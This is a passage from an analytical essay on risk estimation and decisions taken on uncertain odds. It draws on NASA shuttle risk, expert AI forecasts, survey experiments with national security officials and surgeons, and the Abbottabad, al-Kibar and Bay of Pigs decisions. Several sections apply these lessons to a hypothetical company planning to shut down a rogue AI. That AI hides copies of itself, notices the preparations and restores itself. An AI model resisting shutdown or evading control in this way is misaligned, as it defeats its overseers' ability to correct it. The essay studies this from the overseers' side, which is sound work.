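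Feynman suggested that managers gave their figure either to reassure the government so that it would keep paying for the programme, or because they communicated so badly with their engineers that they believed it. NASA also distrusted the methods that might have corrected the figure. The agency's former head of reliability says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "Statistics don't count for anything". A later report by GAO, the American government's audit office, notes that the National Research Council found NASA too reliant on qualitative assessments of risk and recommended numerical ones.

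Past successes had made the managers' optimism worse. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the solid-fuel rockets on several flights, but the shuttles had returned safely. In one case the gas eroded a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the designers had not expected any erosion at all. If a new bridge is still standing but a crack runs a third of the way through one of its beams, engineers should conclude that the design has failed.

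He found the same pattern in the engines. Engineers had originally certified an engine part for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades, they set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest point at which they had found cracks. Later they argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. Each change seemed logical, but together they weakened the safety standard and allowed the shuttle to keep flying. A response team under pressure could similarly loosen its definition of a successful rehearsal after a disappointing one.

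*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), published the year the shuttle last flew, used NASA's most complete risk model and thirty years of experience to estimate how dangerous the shuttle had been at important points in the programme. It put the chance of losing the shuttle and crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper report on NASA's analysis that gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, ending with the loss of Challenger. By the end of the programme the estimated risk had fallen to 1 in 90.

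On these figures, the engineers had underestimated the early danger by a factor of about 10 and the managers by a factor of about 10,000. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is 93 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 10, 22 per cent at the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 at the managers'. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and two in all 135. This record makes the managers' estimate very hard to defend, though it does not confirm every detail of the retrospective model. A leader who had assumed the truth lay between the two groups' estimates would still have been too optimistic.

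Hamlin also found that experience alone did not make the shuttle safer. The risk barely changed during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the two accidents made those causes obvious, and sometimes it rose. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the risk rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank and more debris began to hit the shuttle.

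The shuttle programme's manager told the newspaper that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That goes too far, though Benjamin and colleagues offer some support for it. They took out of the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents and recalculated the risk. Just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what even a detailed assessment would have shown. Risk models of this kind add up the scenarios engineers have thought of and tend to miss unexpected interactions between parts. But one earlier assessment had put the risk at 1 in 35, and the eroded rings were a visible warning.

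Some other new technologies have also proved riskier than expected. A major American study in 1975 estimated that a commercial reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. The actual rate, based on three accidents, has been about once in 5,000 years. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the initial risk of losing a Soviet Molniya or Soyuz rocket, both developed under extreme time pressure, was about ten times what the known dangers would have implied. They found almost no difference for the American Delta rocket, whose designers replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket.

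### Experts on AI progress

An estimate of the chance of stopping an AI system depends partly on what the system can do, and experts have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports forecasts collected in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

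This example is less dramatic than it looks, because the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and according to a reader's comment below the article, earlier systems had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The case for a general bias is stronger because the Forecasting Research Institute had found in 2025 that experts also underestimated progress on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

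Choosing better advisers may not solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about AI and other global risks, which 169 people answered in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Forecasts can also err in both directions. A blogger at Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions for 2025 that were somewhat too high for AI test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

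If the response team underestimates the system, all three steps of its plan could fail for the same reason. A system that programs better than the team believes may also hide copies better, notice the preparations sooner and leave more ways to restore itself. If this lowers the steps' chances of success to 75, 65 and 70 per cent, the plan's chance falls from 61 to 34 per cent. The team could make this mistake on every step even if each specialist assessed her own part carefully.

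The team may avoid the experts' forecasting error because it can test a copy of the system it has to stop, provided that the system does not conceal its abilities. The experts were predicting systems that did not exist yet. Faster progress may also give the team better AI tools for finding copies. The danger is greatest when a company trains a more capable system but still relies on the estimate from a shutdown plan written for an earlier one.

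### Estimating an action that nobody has tried

No single correction suits all these groups. Security officials were overconfident, surgeons expected too many deaths but too few complications, and the Canadian analysts were underconfident. A leader who took 20 points off every estimate would make some of them worse. Before adjusting a figure, she needs evidence of how the people who produced it usually err. Such an adjustment uses past mistakes to correct the probability, unlike lowering an estimate out of caution.

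Both the officials and the surgeons were better at ranking chances than at estimating how high they were. This gives some reason to trust a team's preference for one deletion plan over another, even if its percentages are unreliable. But the company cannot tell from a ranking whether the better plan's chance of success is above its threshold.

The team can rely less on judgement by building the plan from parts it has used before, as the designers of the Delta rocket did. It may have revoked passwords and wiped machines hundreds of times, and can use its records to estimate how likely those steps are to succeed. It would still have to judge how the steps will work together against a system that resists. Benjamin and colleagues warn that tests of separate parts tend not to reveal complex interactions like those that contributed to both shuttle disasters.

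They also suggest how much risk to add for unidentified dangers. For a new technology developed under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety, they would add about four times the known risk. Under extreme pressure they would add up to nine times. If the response team could identify only a 5 per cent chance of failure, these additions would lower the chance of success from 95 per cent to 75 or even 50. The company should act at 75 per cent but not at 50. These multipliers come mostly from rockets and were meant for small risks, so they cannot sensibly apply to a plan that already has a 39 per cent chance of failing. They are still a reason to be more suspicious of a very high estimate for an untried plan than of a moderate one.

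Rocket engineers could also learn from their failures. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault that appeared. An irreversible intervention is more like a first flight. A rogue AI might also deliberately exploit a weakness that, in a rocket, would cause a failure only by chance.

The company can still find out how well its advisers judge probabilities before it needs their estimates. It could ask them to predict the results of security drills and software tests, record the answers and calculate their Brier scores. Friedman needed about twenty minutes per group to run his survey, process the data and give every official individual feedback. Good scores on drills would not prove that the team's 70 per cent estimate is right. But if attempts the team calls 90 per cent likely to work succeed only 60 per cent of the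 time, the leadership should know before it approves an attempt the team cannot repeat.

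## Experiments on how professionals respond to stated odds

When no further work can improve an estimate, decision theory recommends acting if the chance of success is above the threshold and holding off otherwise. Friedman and Zeckhauser studied how national security professionals treat such estimates in a survey experiment in August 2016. The 223 respondents were at the National War College, which trains mid-career American officers and officials. About a third were civilians and 12 per cent were officers from other countries. The response rate was 88 per cent, so the results do not come only from people with a special interest in probability.

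### The War College experiment

Each official read three short invented cases, called vignettes. One described a proposed raid to rescue hostages who might not be at the suspected site. Another described a proposed drone strike on a man who might not be a senior terrorist. The third described a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported plot that might not be genuine.

In the hostage case, rebels are holding five American citizens. Analysts know that the rebels use a rural compound but cannot confirm that the hostages are there. A raid would meet armed resistance, and a long delay might give the rebels time to move the hostages. Some officials read that there was a 60 per cent chance that the hostages were in the compound, and others read 75 per cent. The two versions of each other case also differed by 15 percentage points.

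Three other statements also varied at random. The analysts had either little or a large amount of reliable evidence, their disagreement was either minimal or significant, and they believed that further investigation either could or would not change their assessment substantially. Each statement varied separately, so Friedman and Zeckhauser could measure its individual effect. All the probabilities concerned the diagnosis, not the chance that the action would work.

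The officials then rated, on a 7-point scale, how much they agreed that decision-makers should approve the proposal, that decision-makers should gather more information first, that acting on the available information would be ethically problematic, and that the action would be hard to defend to the public. Average support for approval was 4.9 for the hostage rescue, 4.2 for the drone strike and 2.7 for the travel restrictions.

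The probability, the analysts' disagreement and the chance that the estimate would change all had statistically significant effects on support for acting. The effect of evidence quality narrowly missed statistical significance. The chance that the estimate would change had twice as large an effect on support for gathering more information as on any other rating. The next table gives the average support for gathering more information across all three cases.

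| | Analysts disagree | Analysts largely agree |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate could still change | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| Estimate unlikely to change | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Learning that the estimate was unlikely to change lowered officials' support for delay by 0.88 points when the analysts largely agreed, but by only 0.31 points when they disagreed, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the officials first asked whether waiting would teach them anything and, if it would not, still hesitated when the analysts were divided.

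Friedman and Zeckhauser had not predicted this pattern. They had expected disagreement to matter most for the ethical and political ratings, and they examined how it combined with responsiveness only after finding that disagreement had its largest effect on the wish for more information. The drops of 0.88 and 0.31 differ by about 0.57 points. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating every rating as independent, puts this difference at about two standard errors, close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The finding is plausible, but its exact size is too uncertain for a leader to rely on.

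Even the lowest figure in the table, 4.31, is above the midpoint of the scale, so officials on average still leaned slightly towards gathering more information when the analysts agreed and expected to learn little. This may be a mistake, since information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. But the analysts had ruled out only a substantial change in their estimate of whether the hostages were there, and the officials may have wanted to learn something else, such as how many guards the compound had.

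### Waiting out a disagreement

Suppose half of the company's specialists put the chance of removing the rogue AI at 60 per cent and the other half at 80, and nothing they could learn would change either estimate. If the two groups deserve equal weight, the combined estimate is 70 per cent. An attempt today is worth 52 points and inaction is worth 40. If waiting a week loses 5 points, the estimate will still be 70 per cent but the attempt will be worth only 47, so by this calculation it is a mistake to wait for the specialists to agree.

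The calculation leaves out any value that agreement has in itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that many organisations seek consensus even when their rules do not require it, because consensus makes their actions more legitimate. Giving some members a veto serves a similar purpose. A government that raided the wrong compound would have to explain why it had overruled the analysts who doubted that the hostages were there. The War College officials treated disagreement as politically important, which gives some support to the idea that their hesitation was a safeguard.

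Yet a safeguard of this kind is a reason to reject the raid rather than to postpone it. If no new evidence will arrive, the analysts may be just as divided next week, when the hostages may have gone. Delay then helps only if the analysts might persuade one another. Jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict keep deliberating for this reason, although they hear no new evidence. An organisation that wants its experts to agree before an irreversible intervention could therefore set a deadline for discussion and decide in advance what to do if they still disagree. Without a deadline, a few dissenters could prevent the intervention without having to defend inaction.

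The officials may also have had a good reason to doubt that the estimate was fixed. Analysts often disagree because they have seen different evidence, and sharing it could then change their estimates. The hostage vignette ruled out a substantial change from continuing "to investigate the compound", but not from the analysts spending an afternoon examining each other's reasons. An official who wanted a delay for that purpose would have been following the theory correctly. The ratings cannot show how many officials thought this way, how many wanted political cover and how many simply felt uneasy.

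A leader can tell these possibilities apart by asking the disagreeing specialists whether they have all seen the same evidence. If they have not, a short delay to share the evidence may be worthwhile. If they have, and they have already heard each other's arguments, she has to decide whether acting without agreement is acceptable, and waiting another week won't help her decide.

She also needs advisers who can tell these kinds of doubt apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this ability in 1,000 people recruited online. Each made ten forecasts and rated how much reliable evidence supported each one, how far reasonable people could disagree with it, and how much further study might change it. Only 17 per cent of the forecasts received the same rating on all three scales, and the differences followed a consistent pattern from question to question. When estimating Hillary Clinton's chance of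 winning the 2016 election, for example, people tended to think that they had unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that others could reasonably disagree. The experiment did not test whether people were right about how far their estimates would move.

### How numbers affect the people who receive them

General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009 because this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that the best available chance may still be too low to justify acting. McChrystal's report did not state the chance of success, so nobody could compare it with the minimum needed to justify sending the soldiers.

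Such vagueness is often deliberate. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood in its products. Critics of numerical odds fear that a figure makes a guess look scientific, so that leaders will act too readily or stop looking for evidence too soon. Friedman and colleagues tested this fear on 407 students at two advanced military colleges and on a larger group recruited online. Some read vignettes with phrases such as "likely", while others read the same vignettes with percentages.

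The results contradicted the critics. Among 199 officials who read only a hostage case, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 when the odds were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. But on the same version of the hostage case, their support fell by 0.92, close to the 0.81 drop in the first group. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore rests mostly on one scenario, though the effect appeared in two separate groups. Among the people recruited online, the average drop was 0.45, and this result was much less likely to be chance.

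The verbal and numerical descriptions of the raid may not have conveyed quite the same odds. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into seven equal parts, gave each part a phrase, and used a figure near its middle for the numerical version. An earlier review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in their article, reports how people usually interpret these phrases.

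| Event in the hostage case | Phrase | Number in the other version | Usual reading of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| Soldiers rescue them if they are there | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| American soldiers suffer casualties | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Raid kills or wounds civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

Officials who gave "unlikely" its usual meaning would have put the danger to civilians at less than half the figure in the numerical version, and the overall chance of a rescue at 59 per cent rather than 52. Some of the extra caution among officials who saw numbers may therefore have been a sensible response to worse odds. The verbal version displayed all seven phrases in order, which may have reduced the difference. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether numbers made people think more carefully or merely made them reluctant to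 act on a numerical judgement.

Numbers may also have encouraged officials to combine the chances. Neither version stated the overall chance of a rescue, but anyone with the numbers could multiply 65 per cent by 80 per cent and get 52 per cent. A reader who sees "likely" and "very likely" may conclude that the whole operation is likely to work. "Likely" is also too vague for the company's decision, because it covers roughly 57 to 71 per cent in this scheme and the company's threshold is 62.5 per cent. A leader who hears only that the attempt is likely to succeed cannot tell whether to approve it.

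### How numbers affect the people who make them

Friedman and colleagues then asked the larger group of officials, and another group recruited online, to make their own estimates. Most of the 35 questions were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. About half the participants answered with percentages, and the rest chose from the seven phrases. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the average percentage participants gave within each of the seven parts of the scale. This kept the numerical answers from spreading out more than the verbal ones just because numbers allow finer distinctions.

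Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used words. The officials were already prone to overconfidence, and using numbers made them more so. Their numerical estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 per cent, compared with 19 for the verbal estimates, and this excess certainty accounted for the difference in accuracy.

The size of this effect depends on what people meant by the phrases. Someone might have used "remote" only for a chance of 2 or 3 per cent, even though the survey defined it as anything up to 14 per cent. When Friedman and colleagues instead applied the usual readings from Mosteller and Youtz's review, the numerical estimates were only 6 per cent worse. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the gap. Among officials who were more accurate than the median, estimates in words and in numbers were about equally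 accurate.

These results suggest that the company should ask its specialists for numbers, but give them practice and feedback first. A specialist who thinks a plan will probably work may write "90 per cent" instead of "likely". Her leader might then approve an attempt that "likely" would have left in doubt. Friedman and colleagues favour numerical estimates on balance, and cite evidence that an hour of training can greatly reduce overconfidence.

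### Whether better estimates change surgeons' decisions

In a randomised trial published in 2016, Greg Sacks and colleagues tested whether surgeons make different choices when they see a more objective estimate of risk. They gave a national sample of American surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. A randomly chosen group also saw figures from a risk calculator. Their estimates of the danger of operating were closer to the calculator's figures and varied less, but on average they were no more or less likely than the others to recommend an operation.

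This is surprising because surgeons' beliefs about risk seem closely related to their decisions. In a companion study, *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016), 767 surgeons judged the likely complications and chances of recovery with and without an operation. The four cases involved appendicitis, a bowel obstruction, internal bleeding and a poor blood supply to the gut. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, the surgeons split almost evenly over whether to operate in three of the cases. They were more likely to operate if they saw greater benefits in surgery or greater risks in not operating. Their estimates of the risk of a major complication from one procedure ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

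Several explanations could reconcile the two results. A better estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the surgeon's threshold for operating. Surgeons also have to weigh the danger of operating against the danger of leaving the patient alone. Some may decide first and then judge the risks to fit their decision. In that case their estimates would predict their choices without causing them, and correcting the estimates would have little effect.

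A newer randomised trial, *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception* (2026), found even less influence. It concerned growths in the pancreas that occasionally become dangerous. Doctors monitor these growths with regular scans, and the calculator is meant to help identify patients who can safely stop being scanned. The researchers gave 35 clinicians three written cases and gave another 37 the same cases with the calculator's results. The results made no statistically significant difference to the clinicians' risk estimates or recommendations.

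With 72 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Its published figures for the recommendations are also hard to interpret. The paper reports 66 and 34 per cent for continuing the scans in the third case but describes the difference as non-significant. A gap that large between the groups would normally be significant in a trial of this size, so the percentages may not be shares of each group.

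Clinicians in the same trial also stated what level of risk would make them change their recommendation. The typical answer was 8 or 9 per cent, but in the second case the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 15 per cent. If two clinicians both accepted an estimate of 7 per cent, one with a threshold of 1 per cent would continue the scans and one with a threshold of 15 per cent would stop them. A calculator cannot settle that disagreement, because the clinicians differ over how bad a missed cancer would be compared with years of unnecessary scans.

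Other researchers have tried to make the numbers easier to use. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* notes that risk tools have had limited influence on treatment, and describes a visual display developed with a panel of urologists. Clearer displays could help surgeons who overlook or misunderstand a figure, but would do less for those who understand it and have different thresholds for treatment.

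The surgical trials suggest that the company would be wrong to spend all its effort on the estimate. If its leaders write down their thresholds before they hear the estimate, they can see whether they disagree about the odds or about the stakes.

### Describing the same odds as survival or death

The wording of an estimate can change a decision even when the odds stay the same. For *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic illnesses to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read the chances of living and others the chances of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures described survival.

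A teaching page from Carleton College gives a set of figures for this kind of choice. The numbers below are out of 100 patients.

| Time | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills ten of every 100 patients at the start, but twelve more are alive after five years than with radiation. A reasonable person could choose either treatment, depending on how much she values the next year compared with later ones. Hearing that ten patients die, rather than that 90 live, gives her no reason to change her choice. The wording may affect choices because "ten die" draws attention to an immediate danger that radiation does not have.

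McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy rather than the chances of being alive at different times. The effect of names need not be an error, since a physician may know things about surgery that the figures omit. Life expectancy is an average, so it can hide the chance of dying immediately. The company could similarly mislead its leaders by reporting the average number of copies of the rogue AI that an attempt would remove. A plan that always removes half the copies has the same average as one that removes all of them half the time and none otherwise, but only the second can succeed.

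Later research supports the finding that medical training gives little protection against the effects of framing. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports a study of three ways to describe a treatment's benefit. The treatment seemed least beneficial when described by survival rates and most beneficial when described by the relative reduction in deaths. People made the most accurate decisions when they saw survival rates, death rates and the relative reduction together.

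The company's engineers could describe a second deletion tool in the same three ways, as raising the chance of success from 70 to 80 per cent, lowering the chance of failure from 30 to 20 per cent, or cutting failures by a third. The last description probably sounds the most impressive, but all three describe the same improvement, which is worth 16 points with the company's original values.

*Numbers do not add up* explains that negative wording made people more willing to take risks in the classic experiments on framing, but that with medical treatments, positive wording tends to make the riskier option more attractive. A positive description of an attempt against a rogue AI could therefore make leaders either bolder or more cautious.

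Describing one option to leaders by its good outcome and the other by its bad outcome is more clearly unfair. For example, a briefing might give the 70 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, but the 10 per cent risk that the system escapes during a week's delay. The briefing should give both outcomes for both options: 70 per cent success and 30 per cent failure for the attempt, and a 90 per cent chance of containment and a 10 per cent chance of escape during the delay.

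### What invented cases leave out

No lives depended on the answers to these surveys, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that a survey cannot reproduce the mixture of information and pressure in a real decision. The average support of 4.9 for the hostage rescue therefore does not show that officials would approve such a raid. Comparing versions of a case is more informative, because the versions differ only in what the researchers changed.

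Even the differences found in those comparisons may be larger or smaller in real decisions. Every War College official read a clear sentence on whether the estimate could change. A real briefing might omit that sentence or put it deep in the document, and Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no case in which national security officials had discussed evidence quality, disagreement and responsiveness together. But people often pay little attention to surveys, which makes an effect harder to detect, so officials with a real decision to make might respond more strongly.

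The participants also could not question the analysts. A leader in a real meeting might learn that one analyst's doubts come from a past failure, or that another has staked his reputation on the raid. She may also expect more blame for a raid that fails than for a delay that lets the hostages disappear. A surgeon in a hospital can examine the patient and talk to the family, and may have to answer for a death in court.

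None of these experiments isolated the effect of irreversibility. The War College officials gave the least support to restrictions on air travel, even though a government can lift those and cannot undo a drone strike, perhaps because the restrictions would have disrupted many more people. The averages for delay combine reversible and irreversible actions, so they do not show whether disagreement matters more when an action is final. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend tracing how leaders used each kind of information in actual high-stakes decisions.

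## Four recorded decisions taken on uncertain odds

Records of real decisions reflect some of the pressure that invented cases lack, but they are harder to interpret. People remember the same meeting differently, and the usually quoted figure may describe a plan that nobody carried out. American presidents made three of the decisions below, and an oil company made the fourth.

### The compound in Abbottabad

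Intelligence officers reportedly found the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, by following a man they suspected had once been Osama bin Laden's courier. He had told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before". Friedman (2019) recounts in *War and Chance* that the officers had clear evidence linking the compound to al-Qaeda, and knew that a tall man lived there and never went out. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that much of the evidence would also have fitted another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse.

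In March 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden lived in the Abbottabad compound. The table combines two accounts of their answers, one from Friedman and Zeckhauser and one from NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there | Possible reason to adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95% | Had worked on the search and may have wanted a raid |
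| Most of the advisers | About 80% | None recorded |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% | Said he was aiming low because of past mistakes over Iraq |
| Red team | 30 or 40% | Had orders to be sceptical |

Friedman and Zeckhauser give equal weight to estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent and get an average of 69. Using 30 instead of 40 for the red team lowers the average to 66, and leaving the red team out raises it to 78. Equal weighting also counts 80 per cent only once, although most people in the room seem to have held that estimate. If seven out of ten advisers had said 80 and the other three had said 40, 60 and 95, the average would have been 75.5 per cent.

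Obama reportedly settled on 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he gave the low estimates too much weight, or fell back on 50/50 as people often do when a question is complicated. He may also have lowered the odds for a reason his advisers had already taken into account. Morell had helped assess Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and knew how easily analysts can see a pattern in partial evidence. If Morell lowered his estimate to correct for that habit, he improved it, but Obama would have corrected for it twice by lowering the average again for the same reason.

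Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that they disagreed because of their past experience, so sharing the evidence would not have removed the disagreement. The advisers each explained their views and still didn't know what to do with the result. Obama complained of "not more certainty but more confusion". James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said years later that he had not found the percentages particularly meaningful.

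The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes that 50/50 was an estimate, an objection he makes jointly with Mervyn King. On his reading, Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama's later words fit this quite well. A week after the raid, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation" and explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was in the compound. He used both 50 and 55 to mean that he did not know, so he was probably not reporting a calculation.

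Kay is probably right about what Obama meant, but Obama still needed some view of the odds. He would presumably not have sent soldiers into Pakistan on a 2 per cent chance, so he must have thought the chance was high enough, though he may not have needed to know how high. If the raid was worth attempting whenever the chance of finding bin Laden exceeded 25 per cent, every figure in the table was high enough to justify it and the dispute over them made no difference. If the threshold was 60 per cent, estimates of 50 and 69 per cent would have led to opposite decisions. The accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on give estimates but no threshold, so it is hard to say how much the dispute mattered.

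All of these numbers were estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound. The chance that the raid would kill or capture him had to be lower, because the soldiers could fail even if he was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser report no estimate of that chance. Kay mentions only that Obama knew a similarly daring plan to rescue American hostages from Tehran had ended in fiasco. If we suppose that the raid had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding with bin Laden there, its overall chance was 40 per cent on Obama's figure and 55 per cent on the equal-weight average. During the raid, one of the helicopters crash-landed at the compound, and the soldiers carried on without it.

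The timing of the decision is easier to explain than the odds. Friedman told NPR that by the time of the raid, American officials had been tracking the compound for about nine months and had held about forty intelligence reviews. So in the autumn of 2010 they still had many ways to learn more. Obama did not want to commit himself before they had tried these, although every month increased the risk that bin Laden would notice he was being watched. By April 2011 they had tried nearly all of them and had little more to learn by waiting.

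### The reactor at al-Kibar

The mistakes over Iraq had already affected a decision in 2007, when the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush on the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar. Using words rather than numbers, Hayden judged it nearly certain that the site was part of a weapons programme. He had low confidence in that judgement because the CIA could find neither a plant for reprocessing the reactor's fuel nor any work on a weapon.

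Near-certainty and low confidence can go together, as some invented figures show. Suppose Hayden was at first 95 per cent sure that there was a weapons programme, and the CIA had an even chance of spotting its other parts if they existed. Finding nothing would have lowered his estimate only to about 90 per cent. He could remain nearly certain, but mainly because of what he thought a secret Syrian reactor must be for. Finding those other parts would have been the evidence that could persuade someone who did not share that assumption.

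In a passage of his memoir quoted by Friedman and Zeckhauser, Hayden writes that Bush refused to strike because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was very hard to show when confidence in a weapons programme was low. His administration had justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by the danger that Saddam Hussein would obtain nuclear weapons, a claim based on circumstantial evidence and Saddam's past behaviour. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake over Iraq was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were in their conclusion, rather than reaching the wrong one. Hayden's briefing on Syria gave Bush the separate statement of confidence that had been missing over Iraq.

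This statement may not have decided the matter, because Bush could have reached the same decision after a high-confidence report. Syria was years from having material for a weapon, so even a fully documented weapons programme would not have posed an imminent threat in the ordinary sense.

Waiting seemed to carry little risk for the same reason, but a strike might have become harder long before Syria had a weapon. Bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, and American officials said in April 2008 that the al-Kibar reactor had been close to operating. If they were right, Bush had years before the danger became acute, but perhaps only months to attack with little risk of contamination.

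Nobody knows how waiting would have turned out. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building in September 2007, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. That finding supports American officials' beliefs about the building, but does not show that Syria had the rest of a weapons programme.

### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

President Kennedy inherited the plan to invade Cuba. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the CIA had developed it under President Eisenhower, who recommended in January 1961 that Kennedy continue and speed up the training of a small force of Cuban exiles in Guatemala. The exiles were to land on the coast and bring down Fidel Castro's government. The department's *Editorial Note* describes a Pentagon meeting on 28 January at which Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, in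 effect questioned whether so small a force could achieve anything worthwhile.

A team under Brigadier General David Gray evaluated the plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote in a memorandum on 3 February that timely execution had "a fair chance of ultimate success". That phrase appears in the last of seventeen conclusions, and several of the others qualify it. The chiefs wrote that the air attacks should succeed if they achieved surprise and if the CIA was right about Cuba's air defences. They judged the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the force could eventually lose to the Cuban army.

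The annexes are more discouraging. The ground force had about 826 men, of whom 18 were specifically responsible for supplies. No one in the force had practised an amphibious landing. Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000. The Chiefs knew the exiles' fighting quality only from "second and third hand reports", and recommended sending officers to inspect the exiles.

Friedman reports that Gray later said he and his colleagues had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Gray compared it to a grade of C and put the odds the Chiefs had in mind at roughly three in ten. McNamara also remembered reading it as a warning. But David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, said that the plan "should have accomplished the mission", and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a forecasting workshop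 some sixty years later in which participants gave the phrase values from 15 to 75 per cent. The median was 60, about twice Gray's figure.

Officials also used favourable words for different kinds of success. Two entries in an A-Mark Foundation chronology show how the CIA's planners described the odds. The table compares their words with those of the Chiefs and of McNamara, who spoke after the invasion had failed.

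| Date in 1961 | Who | Words used | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | CIA planners | "Very high" | Holding the landing area long enough to bring in a provisional government |
| 3 February | Joint Chiefs | "Favorable" | Initial military success |
| 3 February | Joint Chiefs | "Fair chance" | Ultimate success |
| February | Richard Bissell of the CIA | "Good chance" | Overthrowing Castro, or at least causing a damaging civil war |
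| 3 May | McNamara | "Marginal" | Success of the plan as finally changed |

These descriptions may be closer than they sound, since a planner could say "very high" and a sceptic "three in ten" without disagreeing much about the military facts. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of the official inquiry, McNamara recalls an understanding that the chance of uprisings was perhaps four or five in ten. The Chiefs had written that the invasion would eventually fail without an uprising or reinforcements. If no reinforcements were coming, and if McNamara's figure assumed that the landing worked, even a 90 per cent chance of holding the beach would give only a 36 to 45 per cent chance of overthrowing Castro. On the same assumptions, the Chiefs' three in ten would imply a 60 to 75 per cent chance of a successful landing, which could fairly be called "favorable".

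The estimate for the uprising was also weakly supported. A planning paper of 16 March, held by the National Archives, predicted that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a force that had gained a foothold and that most of the undecided would wait to see which side was winning. After almost six months of interviewing people and reading records, the CIA's inspector general found "no intelligence evidence" that large numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders, according to the National Security Archive (2026).

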